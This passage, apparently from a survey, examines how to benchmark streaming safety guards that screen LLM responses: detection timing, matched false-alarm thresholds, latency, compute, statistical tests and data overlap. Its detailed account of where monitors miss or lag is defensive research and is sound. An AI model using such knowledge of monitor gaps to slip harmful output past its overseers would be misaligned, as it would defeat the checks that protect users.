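- An exact hit is a first alarm inside the annotated sentence. An earlier alarm is on time but is not an exact hit.
- Detection within k sentences is the share of harmful responses that the guard flags in their first k sentences, counting from the start of the response.
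- The mean first detection sentence is the average position of the first alarm, leaving out missed responses.
- Tokens shown before the stop is the amount of text that the user could read.

Leaving missed responses out of the mean detection point can make a worse guard look faster. If a guard flags five of ten harmful responses in the first sentence and misses the rest, its mean is sentence 1. If another guard flags the same five in the first sentence and the other five in the seventh, its mean is sentence 4, even though it catches all ten and is never slower than the first guard.

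The number of tokens shown also depends on the guard's speed. If the assistant needs g milliseconds per token and the guard needs r milliseconds per decision, *Predict, Don't React* estimates the extra tokens that reach the user while the guard is deciding as

extra tokens = max(0, ⌈r/g⌉ − 1)

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. A guard that takes 25 milliseconds beside an assistant that takes 10 lets two extra tokens through. A guard that is faster than the assistant lets none through.

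### The Qwen3GuardTest timing sets

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes two test sets for timing, which the Qwen team built from public benchmarks and its own collection of reasoning traces. Annotators marked the first sentence in which each response became unsafe or controversial. The team removed responses with inconsistent annotations, leaving 813 ordinary responses and 569 that include the model's reasoning. This probably made the test easier, since people tend to disagree when the harm emerges gradually.

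On the 813 ordinary responses, Qwen3Guard-Stream's first alarm falls inside the annotated sentence in nearly 86% of cases. When responses include reasoning, it detects the harm within 128 tokens in about 66.8% of cases, and detects the rest later or not at all. The Qwen3Guard report doesn't make clear whether those tokens count from the start of the text or from the annotated sentence. A delay matters less in a product that hides the reasoning, because an alarm is still useful if it comes before the answer starts.

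*Predict, Don't React* ran the 813 responses through several sizes of Qwen3Guard-Stream, under strict mapping, and of StreamGuard:

| Model | On time | Late | Missed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream-0.6B | 88.3% | 2.1% | 9.6% | 95.0 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B | 91.0% | 2.7% | 6.3% | 96.8 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% | 95.9 |
| StreamGuard, Gemma 3, 0.3B | 91.3% | 4.0% | 4.8% | 97.6 |
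| StreamGuard, Llama 3, 1B | 92.9% | 1.6% | 5.5% | 97.2 |
| StreamGuard, Llama 3, 3B | 92.4% | 2.8% | 4.8% | 97.6 |
| StreamGuard, Llama 3, 8B | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 97.5 |

Size makes little difference here. From smallest to largest, the three Qwen models miss 78, 51 and 64 responses.

The F1 column gives no information beyond the share of missed responses, because all 813 responses are harmful and F1 therefore depends only on recall. For example, Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B's recall of 92.1% gives an F1 of 95.9. F1 also makes differences look smaller, since a rise in misses from 4.9% to 9.6% lowers it by only 2.5 points.

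False alarms also don't lower a model's score on this set. The 0.3B Gemma model misses fewer harmful responses than any of the Qwen models, but it also wrongly flags 11.6% of the safe XSTest responses.

Zibakhsh and colleagues corrected for this by setting each guard's threshold on 1,703 safe responses before running it on the 813 harmful ones. They compared ToRA with Qwen3Guard-Stream-0.6B and with SingProbe, a small classifier that reads the assistant's hidden states:

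| Guard | Caught at 5% false alarms | Median delay | Caught at 1% false alarms | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream-0.6B | 84.7% | 7 tokens | 61.0% | 17 tokens |
| ToRA | 83.6% | 5 tokens | 59.5% | 8.3 tokens |
| SingProbe | 71.8% | 7 tokens | 48.5% | 12 tokens |

The small Qwen model misses 9.6% of the unsafe responses at its default setting, 15.3% when limited to flagging 5% of safe responses, and 39% when that limit is 1%. It also takes longer to flag them as the limit tightens, because a higher threshold requires stronger evidence. The limits didn't hold on other text. On BeaverTails, the threshold set for the 5% limit flagged 8.6% of safe responses.

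### When harm begins later

In 91% of the 813 responses, the sentence annotated as the start of the harm is the first one. The harm begins later in only about 73 responses, too few to show whether a guard can follow a long answer that starts out harmless and react when it becomes harmful.

It also hides early alarms, since a guard can't raise an alarm before the first sentence. On-time alarms include early ones but exact hits don't, so the difference between the two rates gives a rough estimate of how many alarms were early. Qwen3Guard-Stream's on-time rates are 2 to 5 points above its exact-hit rate of 86%, or about 19 to 41 responses. If both teams ran the guard the same way, it raised the alarm too early in somewhere between a quarter and just over half of the 73 responses where an early alarm was possible.

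*NExT-Guard* found the same tendency with more precise labels. Annotators marked the harmful tokens in 300 responses chosen because the harm was easy to locate. Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B and the 7B Streaming Content Monitor tended to intervene before the first marked token, while the paper's own guard intervened closer to it. The paper attributes the early interventions to suspicious keywords, but some may instead be reasonable predictions that harmful text would follow.

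WildGuardTest has longer responses, and guards take longer to catch the harm in them. Yu and colleagues measured detection in SentGuard's "sentences", which are pieces of about ten tokens:

| Guard on WildGuardTest | Within 1 | Within 2 | Within 6 | Mean first detection | Safe responses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SentGuard (4B) | 83.5% | 88.7% | 94.4% | 2.6 | 4.5% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 64.1% | 71.5% | 79.6% | 8.3 | 7.9% |
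| Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B | 33.8% | 52.8% | 67.3% | 13.2 | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 23.4% | 39.4% | 72.6% | 8.2 | 16.3% |

Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B flags about 90% of the responses in Qwen's set on time, but only 53% of those in WildGuardTest within the first two pieces. Part of the difference arises because the WildGuardTest measure counts from the start of the response, so a guard that correctly flags harm first appearing in the tenth piece gets no credit. WildGuardTest labels only whole responses, so these results can't establish whether the later alarms were slow or came as soon as the harm appeared.

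The mean of 13.2 is also not typical, because a few very late alarms raise it. Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B catches more than half of all harmful responses by the second piece, so its median first detection is at most 2.

On WildGuardTest, SentGuard reads an average of 4.67% of a harmful response before stopping it, which saves about 451 tokens. That works out to stopping after roughly 22 tokens of a 470-token answer. At that point many answers probably contain little more than an agreement to help, so SentGuard may be reacting to the harmful prompt together with that agreement. It flags only 4.5% of safe responses, so it isn't stopping early by flagging everything.

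Much of this speed comes from training on partial responses. The same model caught 88.7% of the harmful WildGuardTest responses within two pieces when trained on both partial and complete responses, compared with 61.3% when trained only on complete ones.

### Delay and computation

Reusing a full-response guard on partial text can be expensive. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* simulates this with Qwen3Guard-Gen, resubmitting the whole response after every 32 tokens. The processing time grows much faster than the response does, while Qwen3Guard-Stream's time grows almost in proportion to length. The report gives only relative times, but counting tokens shows why. For a response of T tokens, the generative guard reads

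32 + 64 + 96 + … + T = T × (T/32 + 1) / 2

tokens in total. That is 1,760 for a 320-token response and 16,896 for one of 1,024 tokens, or 5.5 and 16.5 times the length of the response. A system that stores its earlier computations can avoid much of this rereading, so the simulation shows the cost of a simple implementation, not a limit on generative guards.

The other developers measured delay in different ways, so the table converts their results to added time per token. The percentages for SentGuard assume an assistant that writes 40 tokens per second.

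| System | How it runs | Added per token | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| SingProbe | On a 0.6B assistant's hidden states | 0.05 ms | 1–2% |
| ToRA | Inside a 0.6B assistant | 0.11 ms | 3–4% |
| Kelp | On the assistant's hidden states | 0.42 ms | 1.9% |
| SentGuard, buffered | Checks one piece while the assistant writes the next | 0.23 ms | 0.9% |
| SentGuard, blocking | The assistant waits for every check | 3.6 ms | 14% |
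| Qwen3Guard-Stream-0.6B | On the same processor as a 0.6B assistant | 2.3–3.5 ms | 84–89% |

The tests used different hardware, so small differences between their results mean little. The percentage increase in time also depends on the assistant's speed. In the test by Li and colleagues, Kelp raised the time for 1,024 tokens from 22.68 to 23.10 seconds. This added about 0.4 milliseconds to the roughly 22 milliseconds the assistant already needed per token, an increase of about 2%. For an assistant that needed only 10 milliseconds per token, the same addition would be an increase of about 4%.

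Yu and colleagues estimated SentGuard's delays by replaying responses. Each check takes 36 milliseconds, so waiting for all 16 checks in an average 160-token response adds 576 milliseconds. With a buffer, only the last check delays the end of the response, as long as the guard checks each piece faster than the assistant writes the next. At 320 tokens per second, the assistant writes faster than the guard can check, and the delay rises to just over 100 milliseconds.

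The buffer also delays the start of the response. At 40 tokens per second, the assistant takes 250 milliseconds to write the first ten tokens and the guard takes another 36 to check them, so the user waits almost 0.3 seconds for the first words. The buffer hides the guard's work but doesn't reduce it, since the guard still runs 16 times.

A separate guard can avoid slowing the assistant if it has its own processor. *Predict, Don't React* timed StreamGuard models from 0.3 to 8 billion parameters at 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds per decision. An 8B Llama assistant needed 9.8 milliseconds per token, so even the largest guard just kept up on average. A 70B assistant needed 99.2 milliseconds per token, about ten times as long as the 8B guard needed per decision. With a large assistant, a smaller guard therefore saves computation but hardly changes the response speed for the user.

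*PGuard* (2026) offers two further ways to save computation. The first is to score the text only once every p tokens, which delays some alarms by up to p − 1 tokens. The paper's analysis of early detection uses scores at every token, so it doesn't include this delay. The second is to pass flagged content to a slower reasoning guard and check everything else with a classifier that needs less computation.

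### Refusals and compute in real traffic

Benchmarks can't show how often a guard interrupts ordinary users. Anthropic has published such figures for the classifiers that screen its Claude models for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first system, which *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes, refused 0.38% of production traffic and added 23% to the computing cost, according to Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Their own paper compares four later configurations:

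| System | Compute (last generation = 100) | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| Last generation: separate prompt and response classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the prompt and response together | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one for flagged exchanges | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, external classifier for flagged exchanges | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final system starts with a linear probe, a very small classifier that reads the assistant's hidden states. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, and a weighted combination of the two scores determines whether the system refuses. About 50 of every 100,000 queries end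 in a refusal.

The probe saves so much because screening all the traffic was the main expense. In the earlier two-stage system, the small classifier that did this accounted for about 77% of the cost, while the larger one handled only a tenth of the traffic. If the last-generation system added 23% to the cost of running the assistant, as reported for the original, the final system would add less than 1%.

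The fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.050% overstates the benefit of the new design. The last-generation system in the table has the same basic structure as the 2025 one but a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so most of the improvement came before the switch to probes. The final system refuses slightly more than the two configurations before it but uses less compute.

These rates count all refusals, including correct ones, so 0.050% is an upper limit on the share of queries that the final system wrongly refused during the month-long trial. It isn't comparable to the 4.0% of safe WildGuardTest responses that Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B flags. Anthropic's classifiers detect one narrow group of harms in traffic mostly unrelated to those harms, while WildGuardTest covers many harms and includes many safe answers to harmful requests.

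Even a threshold set on real conversations may not give the same refusal rate elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues calibrated the first two systems in the table to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, but the systems refused 0.073% and 0.038% of production traffic. A team can also retrain a guard on content it wrongly blocks. In preliminary experiments, *Constitutional Classifiers* reduced false alarms by adding training examples from harmless topics that an earlier version had refused too often.

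## How should guard models of different sizes and designs be compared?

In a fair comparison, every guard classifies the same responses under the same policy, with each threshold set to stop the same share of safe responses, and the guards are then compared on which harmful responses they catch. Published comparisons often skip at least one of these steps, and some reported leads shrink or reverse once researchers add the missing step. Test sets are also often too small. XSTest, for example, has only 78 harmful responses, too few to distinguish guards whose scores differ by two points.

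### Give every guard the same task

All the guards should classify the same items with the same labels, and those that accept a written policy should be given the same one. An unreadable answer should count as an error. Ovalle and colleagues left Qwen3Guard out of their comparison on public benchmarks because its policy is fixed. A team considering a fixed-policy guard should still test it, since any mismatch between the guard's policy and the team's will affect the team's users too.

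The evaluator should choose strict or loose mapping once, using separate data, instead of picking whichever scores higher on each benchmark. The choice matters much less when the evaluator matches false-positive rates. On the requests in Ovalle and colleagues' own test, Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B's default F1 is 14.4 points higher under strict mapping than under loose mapping. When the model is limited to flagging at most 5% of safe requests, it catches 43.2% of harmful requests with the strict score and 47.1% with the loose score. On responses, the corresponding figures are 66.3% and 64.9%.

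### Match false alarms per response

A full-response guard can give each response one score, but a streaming guard gives a score at every check. An evaluator can reduce these to one number, the highest threshold at which the trigger rule would still stop the response. For a rule that requires two alarms in a row, this is

response score = max over t of min(s_t, s_(t+1))

where s_t is the score at token t. In the earlier example of trigger rules, the tokens scored 0.1, 0.6, 0.2, 0.7, 0.8, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.4. Each rule gives that response a different score:

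| Trigger rule | Response score | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Any alarm | 0.8 | Highest token score |
| Two alarms in a row | 0.7 | Lower score of the best neighbouring pair |
| Four alarms in total | 0.6 | Fourth-highest token score |
| Final score only | 0.4 | Last token score |

The same procedure then works for both designs:

1. Run the guard on safe responses set aside for tuning.
2. Choose the lowest threshold that stops at most 5% of them, or whatever share the product can tolerate.
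3. Apply that threshold unchanged to the test set, and report the share of harmful responses caught and the share of safe responses stopped.

The tuning set has to be fairly large. If a threshold stops 50 of 1,000 safe responses, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3.8% to 6.5%. With a 1% limit, where it stops 10 of 1,000, the range is 0.5% to 1.8%. The rate on the test set may therefore differ from the target, so the evaluator should report it too.

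Tuning on the test items makes a guard look slightly better than it is. Goehausen and Sousa (2026), in *Gate AI*, acknowledge this problem in some of their comparisons of a commercial detector for prompt attacks. For their main results, they chose a single threshold on held-out data and applied it to all 16 benchmarks. This is more realistic than using a separate threshold for each benchmark, because a product normally runs with one threshold.

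The data used to tune thresholds must also include safe text. *Baszta* (2026) describes a Polish classifier with five harm categories and a benchmark of 520 prompts, none of them safe. With thresholds that maximized F1 on part of this benchmark, the classifier flagged every safe text in another dataset. After the developers refitted the thresholds on data that included safe text, it flagged 5.5%, but its average F1 over the five categories on the original benchmark fell from 0.700 to 0.496.

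Guards should be compared after their thresholds are tuned on the same items. Baszta first appeared to beat Sójka, an older Polish guard, by 0.699 to 0.619 on that average, but Baszta had tuned thresholds while Sójka used its default of 0.5. When the developers tuned both on the same items, Sójka led by 0.782 to 0.712. One category had only four positive examples, and the 95% interval for the difference ran from a 26-point lead for Sójka to a 5-point lead for Baszta. The second comparison therefore doesn't show that Sójka is better, but it does show that Baszta's original lead came from unequal tuning.

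### When the default threshold is the right test

F1 at the default threshold is the right measure when a team will use the guard as its developer supplies it, for example because the team has no labelled data for tuning or because an online service returns only "safe" or "unsafe". In these cases, a guard with excellent scores will still perform badly if its threshold is badly placed. Default F1 also tests whether the developer chose a sensible threshold for the policy.

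A guard's F1 score should appear beside its false-positive rate, since guards with similar F1 scores can differ widely in how much harmless content they flag. *Exstill* reports a vendor's test of its own 4-billion-parameter guard, which came within one F1 point of Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B but flagged 9.8% of harmless content, less than half the Qwen model's rate. A team comparing guards also has to allow for the share of harmful items in its own traffic, because F1 changes with that share even when a guard's error rates stay the same.

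### Change one factor at a time

Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B and Qwen3Guard-Stream-0.6B differ in too many ways for a comparison of the two to show what causes a loss. An evaluator instead needs pairs of guards that differ in only one respect:

| Factor | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Base model | Design, training data, trigger rule |
| Form of verdict | Written label or classification head | Base model, training examples, finished text |
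| Visible text | Finished response or every prefix | Weights |
| Trigger rule | Any alarm, two in a row, or another rule | Weights and token scores |

After each change, the evaluator should reset the threshold to keep the false-positive rate per response the same. Otherwise, a guard that has only become stricter can appear better or worse at recognizing harm.

The last two rows of the table require no training. An evaluator can run a streaming guard once, save its score at every token, and calculate the result for any trigger rule. Using only the final token's score gives a full-response verdict from the same weights. Qwen3Guard-Stream's weights are public, so outside researchers could measure how much of its loss comes from the trigger rule. The effect of size is harder to isolate because it requires models trained on the same data. With two sizes of each of the two designs, evaluators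 could test whether the losses from size and design add up.

### Languages, harm types and cost

An average can hide the failures that matter most to a particular product. Ovalle and colleagues held every guard to the same overall 5% limit and counted the harmful items each one caught in each category. Iris caught 75 of 79 responses about non-sexual harm to children, while the best other guard caught 34. Iris caught 96 of 157 requests about chemical weapons, while the best other guards caught 103.

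The gap on child safety is far too large to be chance, but the seven-item gap on chemical weapons could easily be. Checking many categories also makes chance findings more likely. Even if two guards were equally good in 14 independent categories, tests at the usual 5% significance level would have about an even chance of finding at least one statistically significant difference. The same caution applies to results by language. If a product uses one threshold for all languages, its developers should report both recall and the false-positive rate for each language at that threshold.

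Parameter counts are a poor measure of cost. A rough estimate of the computation is

operations = 2 × active parameters × tokens processed

where "active" means the parameters that the model actually uses for each token. With a 300-token prompt and a 400-token response, a 0.6B streaming guard that stores its earlier work needs about 0.84 trillion operations, and an 8B one needs 11.2 trillion. Ovalle and colleagues estimated the computation for each guard in their tests more precisely:

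| Guard | Total parameters | Tokens written per item | Trillion operations per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 28.7 billion | 0 | 9.8 |
| Shieldstral | 3 billion | 1 | 19.9 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 8 billion | 12 | 27.4 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, low effort | 21 billion | 146 | 14.6 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, high effort | 21 billion | 1,758 | 29.9 |

Iris has by far the most parameters in this table but needs the least computation. It still has to keep all 28.7 billion parameters in memory, so a company whose processors have little memory might be unable to run it. A full comparison therefore needs to measure memory use and delay as well as operations, with every guard run on the same hardware and the same responses.

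### How large a difference has to be

Suppose a guard catches 70 of XSTest's 78 harmful responses, or 89.7%. A different sample of 78 would probably have given a different figure. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian equivalent for small test sets. With p for the observed share, n for the number of items and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the Wilson interval is

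(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 70 of 78, this gives about 81% to 95%. A guard that caught 68 or 72 would have a largely overlapping interval.

The more familiar formula, p ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n), understates the uncertainty in small samples. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations with 100 items, its "95%" intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. When a guard makes no errors, the formula gives an interval of zero width. For example, PolyGuard-Qwen-7B caught all 100 prompts in SimpleSafetyTests, so its interval is 100% to 100% under this formula, compared with 96.3% to 100% under the Wilson method.

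Two guards tested on the same items can be compared more precisely than their separate intervals suggest. Both usually catch the obvious cases and miss the hardest ones, so only the items on which they disagree help to separate them. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends reporting the differences between models and the paired standard errors for this reason. Suppose guards A and B classify the same 1,000 items:

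| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 860 | 40 |
| A wrong | 22 | 78 |

A is right on 900 items and B on 882, a difference of 1.8 points. If the guards were equally accurate, each would be expected to win about half of the 62 disagreements. McNemar's test measures how far the split is from even:

(|40 − 22| − 1)² / (40 + 22) = 289 / 62 ≈ 4.7

The test statistic exceeds 3.84, the usual cut-off for significance at the 5% level, and the p-value is about 0.03, so a split this uneven would be unlikely if the guards were equally good. The paired 95% interval for A's lead is roughly 0.3 to 3.3 points. An evaluator who treated the results as separate samples would get −0.9 to 4.5 points and could not rule out a tie.

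The evaluator should run this test separately on harmful and safe items. A might be right in 35 of its 40 disagreements with B on harmful items, while B is right in 17 of 22 on safe ones. A would then catch 30 more harmful items but raise 12 more false alarms, so it might simply be stricter. In an extreme case from *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025), two guards did not differ significantly in overall accuracy on one test set (p = 0.076), but one flagged all 100 harmless items and the other correctly passed 58.

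McNemar's test compares right and wrong answers, so it doesn't apply directly to F1. A paired bootstrap does:

1. Draw as many items as the test set contains, at random and with replacement, so that some items appear several times and others not at all.
2. Calculate both guards' F1 on this sample and record the difference.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times.
4. Discard the lowest 2.5% and highest 2.5% of the differences. The rest span the 95% interval.

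Resampling harmful and safe items separately keeps their proportions fixed. *OSGuard* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents that operate computers, uses a paired bootstrap with 10,000 samples. Gemini 3 Pro Preview clearly leads GPT 5.1 in accuracy, by 16.6 ± 5.9 points. GPT 5.1's 3.1-point lead over Claude Sonnet 4.5 is smaller than its 6.2-point margin of error, so the test doesn't show which is better. Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals were also too narrow on small samples.

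Related items need to stay together in these calculations. For example, SafeRLHF has two responses to each prompt, so an evaluator should resample prompts instead of individual responses. The documentation for *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, cites work showing that standard errors can be more than three times as large when they account for repeated answers to the same item.

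Distinguishing guards with similar scores takes a lot of data, even with paired tests. If two guards differ by two points in recall and disagree on 10% of harmful responses, an evaluator needs about 2,000 harmful responses for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. BeaverTails, the largest response set in the usual collection, has 1,733.

None of these calculations includes variation between training runs. *Predict, Don't React* reports results from three runs with different random seeds, which change details such as the order of the training examples. On the HarmBench prompts, the 1B StreamGuard model averages 94.8 F1 with a standard deviation of 2.9, while the 8B model averages 99.7 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Large models can vary too, as the 8B guard's XSTest score had a standard deviation of 2.3 points in an experiment in which a single model wrote all the continuations for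 training.

The choice of training seed matters for claims about a model size or method, because one lucky run could make a 1B model look as good as an 8B one. It matters less to a team choosing between two released guards, because the team will deploy those exact weights.

### Overlap between training and test data

StreamGuard was trained on the training sets of several benchmarks that *Predict, Don't React* uses to test it. This is common and doesn't mean the training data included the test items. But a benchmark's training and test sets share sources, writing styles and labelling rules, so the guard can learn features that help on the benchmark but not on other text.

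On prompts under strict mapping, the 8B StreamGuard leads Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B by an average of 2.0 points on the three sets with matching training data (ToxicChat, Aegis 2.0 and WildGuardTest). Its lead is 2.8 points on Aegis, the predecessor of Aegis 2.0, but only 0.6 on the other three sets. This suggests that familiar data helps somewhat, though both guards score at least 99 on two of those last three sets, which leaves little room for a lead.

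In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how familiar data affects the scores of malicious-prompt detectors, using simple classifiers that read a language model's hidden states. One classifier had an AUROC of 0.997 on test items from the same datasets as its training data. When Fomin held out each dataset in turn for testing and trained on the rest, the AUROC fell to 0.912. Accuracy fell by 1 to 25 points on the six datasets with official test sets.

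Many of Fomin's datasets contain only malicious or only harmless prompts, so a classifier can label a prompt correctly by recognizing which dataset it came from. A separate classifier identified the source dataset 96.6% of the time. This shortcut is less useful in a mixed dataset such as WildGuardTest, but accuracy still fell by 12.5 points across five mixed datasets.

Exact copies are a more serious problem. *Baszta* reports that 899 of the 900 items in one Polish benchmark were in the classifier's training data, so its score of 0.997 F1 for detecting unsafe text on that benchmark was excluded. The check ignored capitals and spacing but otherwise looked only for identical text, so it would have missed a reworded copy. To find near-copies, Goehausen and Sousa broke prompts into five-character pieces and grouped prompts that shared at least about 80% of them. They then put each group entirely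 in either the training data or the test data.

Outsiders can run such checks only if the developer discloses the training data. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes the training examples as a mixture of human-annotated and synthetic data but doesn't name the source datasets, so readers can't tell how closely the training data resembled each benchmark. StreamGuard therefore shouldn't be marked down against Qwen3Guard because its developer disclosed more about the training data. The two models can be compared fairly on a new test set that neither developer has seen.

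### Responses from the model that the guard will protect

Most public response sets contain answers from older models. Li and colleagues, who developed Kelp, built StreamGuardBench to test guards on what the protected model itself writes. They had ten open models, five text-only and five that also read images, answer prompts from four safety datasets. Each model always chose its most probable next token and could write up to 2,048 tokens. The benchmark contains 268,000 labelled prompt-response pairs, divided into training and test sets for each model.

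Given the same 1,725 WildGuard test prompts, Llama-3.1-8B wrote 206 harmful responses and Qwen3-8B wrote 284. A guard that caught 90% of the harmful responses and flagged 5% of the safe ones in each set would score 0.79 F1 on the Llama responses and 0.84 on the Qwen responses, only because Qwen wrote more harmful ones.

StreamGuardBench still uses benchmark prompts instead of ordinary traffic, and Kimi-K2 supplied most of the labels. If Kimi-K2 matched human labels as often as in its trial (97%), about 52 of the 1,725 test labels for each model would be wrong, which is a lot when only 206 to 284 responses are harmful.

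Li and colleagues also used the benchmark to test whether a detector can learn from another model's responses. To protect Qwen3-8B, they trained Kelp on responses from different models. Responses from Qwen3-14B worked nearly as well as Qwen3-8B's own, but those from Llama-3.1-8B worked noticeably worse, especially for streaming F1. Training on a mixture of responses from all the other models narrowed the gap. The researchers suggest that model families refuse requests and divide text into tokens differently, which changes how evidence of harm builds up during a response.

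Kelp reads the assistant's hidden states, so it may be more sensitive to such differences than a guard that reads text, but text-based guards are affected too. In their calibration study, Liu and colleagues scored older guards separately on responses from ten models. The original Llama Guard had an F1 of 44.4 on Llama 2's responses and 74.6 on Koala's. The ranking of guards also changed. Llama Guard 2 scored higher than the stricter version of Aegis-Guard on Llama 2's responses (71.4 to 31.2) but lower on Zephyr's (78.4 to 89.3). Different shares of harmful responses probably explain part of this, but a team using these scores would still choose a different guard depending on which assistant wrote the test responses.

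### Guards with different tokenizers

Model families use different tokenizers to divide text into tokens. If one guard's tokenizer keeps "fertilizer" whole and another's splits it into three pieces, the second guard makes three checks on that word instead of one, and could raise two alarms in a row within it. Delays measured in tokens also wouldn't be directly comparable between the two guards.

In its timing test, *Predict, Don't React* measures text in Qwen tokens for every guard. It adds one token at a time, converts the tokens so far back into ordinary text and gives that text to each guard. It skips a step if the tokens end partway through a character, which can happen because some characters take several tokens. All the guards therefore decide at the same points in the text.

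This puts guards from other families at a slight disadvantage, because a prefix may end where their tokenizers would not have split the text. An evaluator could avoid favouring any family by checking at fixed character intervals and reporting delays in characters. Before deployment, the team should also test the guard with the assistant's real tokens and whatever conversion the live system will use.

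### Copying baseline scores or rerunning them

Copying a rival model's published scores saves computation and avoids understating its performance through a poor prompt or wrong settings, since its developers presumably knew how to run it. Copying may also be the only option if the weights aren't public.

Rerunning the rival guard ensures that both guards see the same items under the same rules. It also provides a verdict for each item, which McNemar's test and the paired bootstrap require. *Predict, Don't React* uses both copied and rerun scores, and they rank the guards differently on XSTest. The copied score for Qwen3Guard-Stream-0.6B under strict mapping is 84.8, just above the 84.6 of the 1B StreamGuard. Rerun with its official code, the Qwen model scored 83.8, just below StreamGuard.

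At 8 billion parameters, StreamGuard leads by 2.4 points using the copied score and by 1.0 using the rerun score as printed. The false-positive rates suggest that the paper swapped the strict and loose results. If so, the rerun lead is 1.9 points. With only 78 harmful responses, none of these gaps shows which guard is better.

The best approach is to rerun the rival guard and check the result against its published score. A large difference often points to a wrong template, mapping or set of test items, and researchers should report both scores if they can't explain it. If they have only published figures, they can follow Goehausen and Sousa and set their own guard to the rival's published false-positive rate. This removes differences in strictness but doesn't allow a paired test.

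### A reporting checklist and a minimum local test

A comparison of guard models should report:

- the exact model versions, prompt templates and policy
- the source and language of the test items, the models that wrote the responses, and the numbers of harmful and safe items
- the mapping, threshold and trigger rule, and the data used to choose them
- the numbers of harmful responses caught and safe responses stopped, at the default threshold and at a matched false-positive rate
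- the score of a guard that flags everything
- paired intervals for the main differences, and the number of training runs
- the training datasets and any check for overlap
- delay, computation and memory on named hardware
- which baseline scores the authors copied and which they reran

A team that only wants to know whether a published score applies to its own product can run a much smaller test, with about 1,000 responses to ordinary users and 150 harmful responses, preferably all from its own assistant. If the assistant refuses so often that it produces too few harmful responses, the next best source is a less restricted model from the same family. Two people should label the harmful set under the team's own policy.

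The ordinary responses need less work because nearly all of them should be safe. The team can run the complete guard, including its trigger rule, and read only the responses it stops. Five false alarms in 1,000 would suggest a true false-alarm rate of about 0.2% to 1.2%. If the team wants to choose its own threshold, it needs another 1,000 ordinary responses for tuning. It can keep all 150 harmful responses for the test, because the threshold depends only on the safe ones.

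If the guard catches 135 of the 150 harmful responses, its true recall is probably between 84% and 94%. A test of this size can reveal a guard that catches only 60% of the harm in this product despite an excellent benchmark score, but it can't separate two guards whose recall differs by a couple of points. The team should repeat the test in every language it serves and for any type of harm it especially needs to catch.
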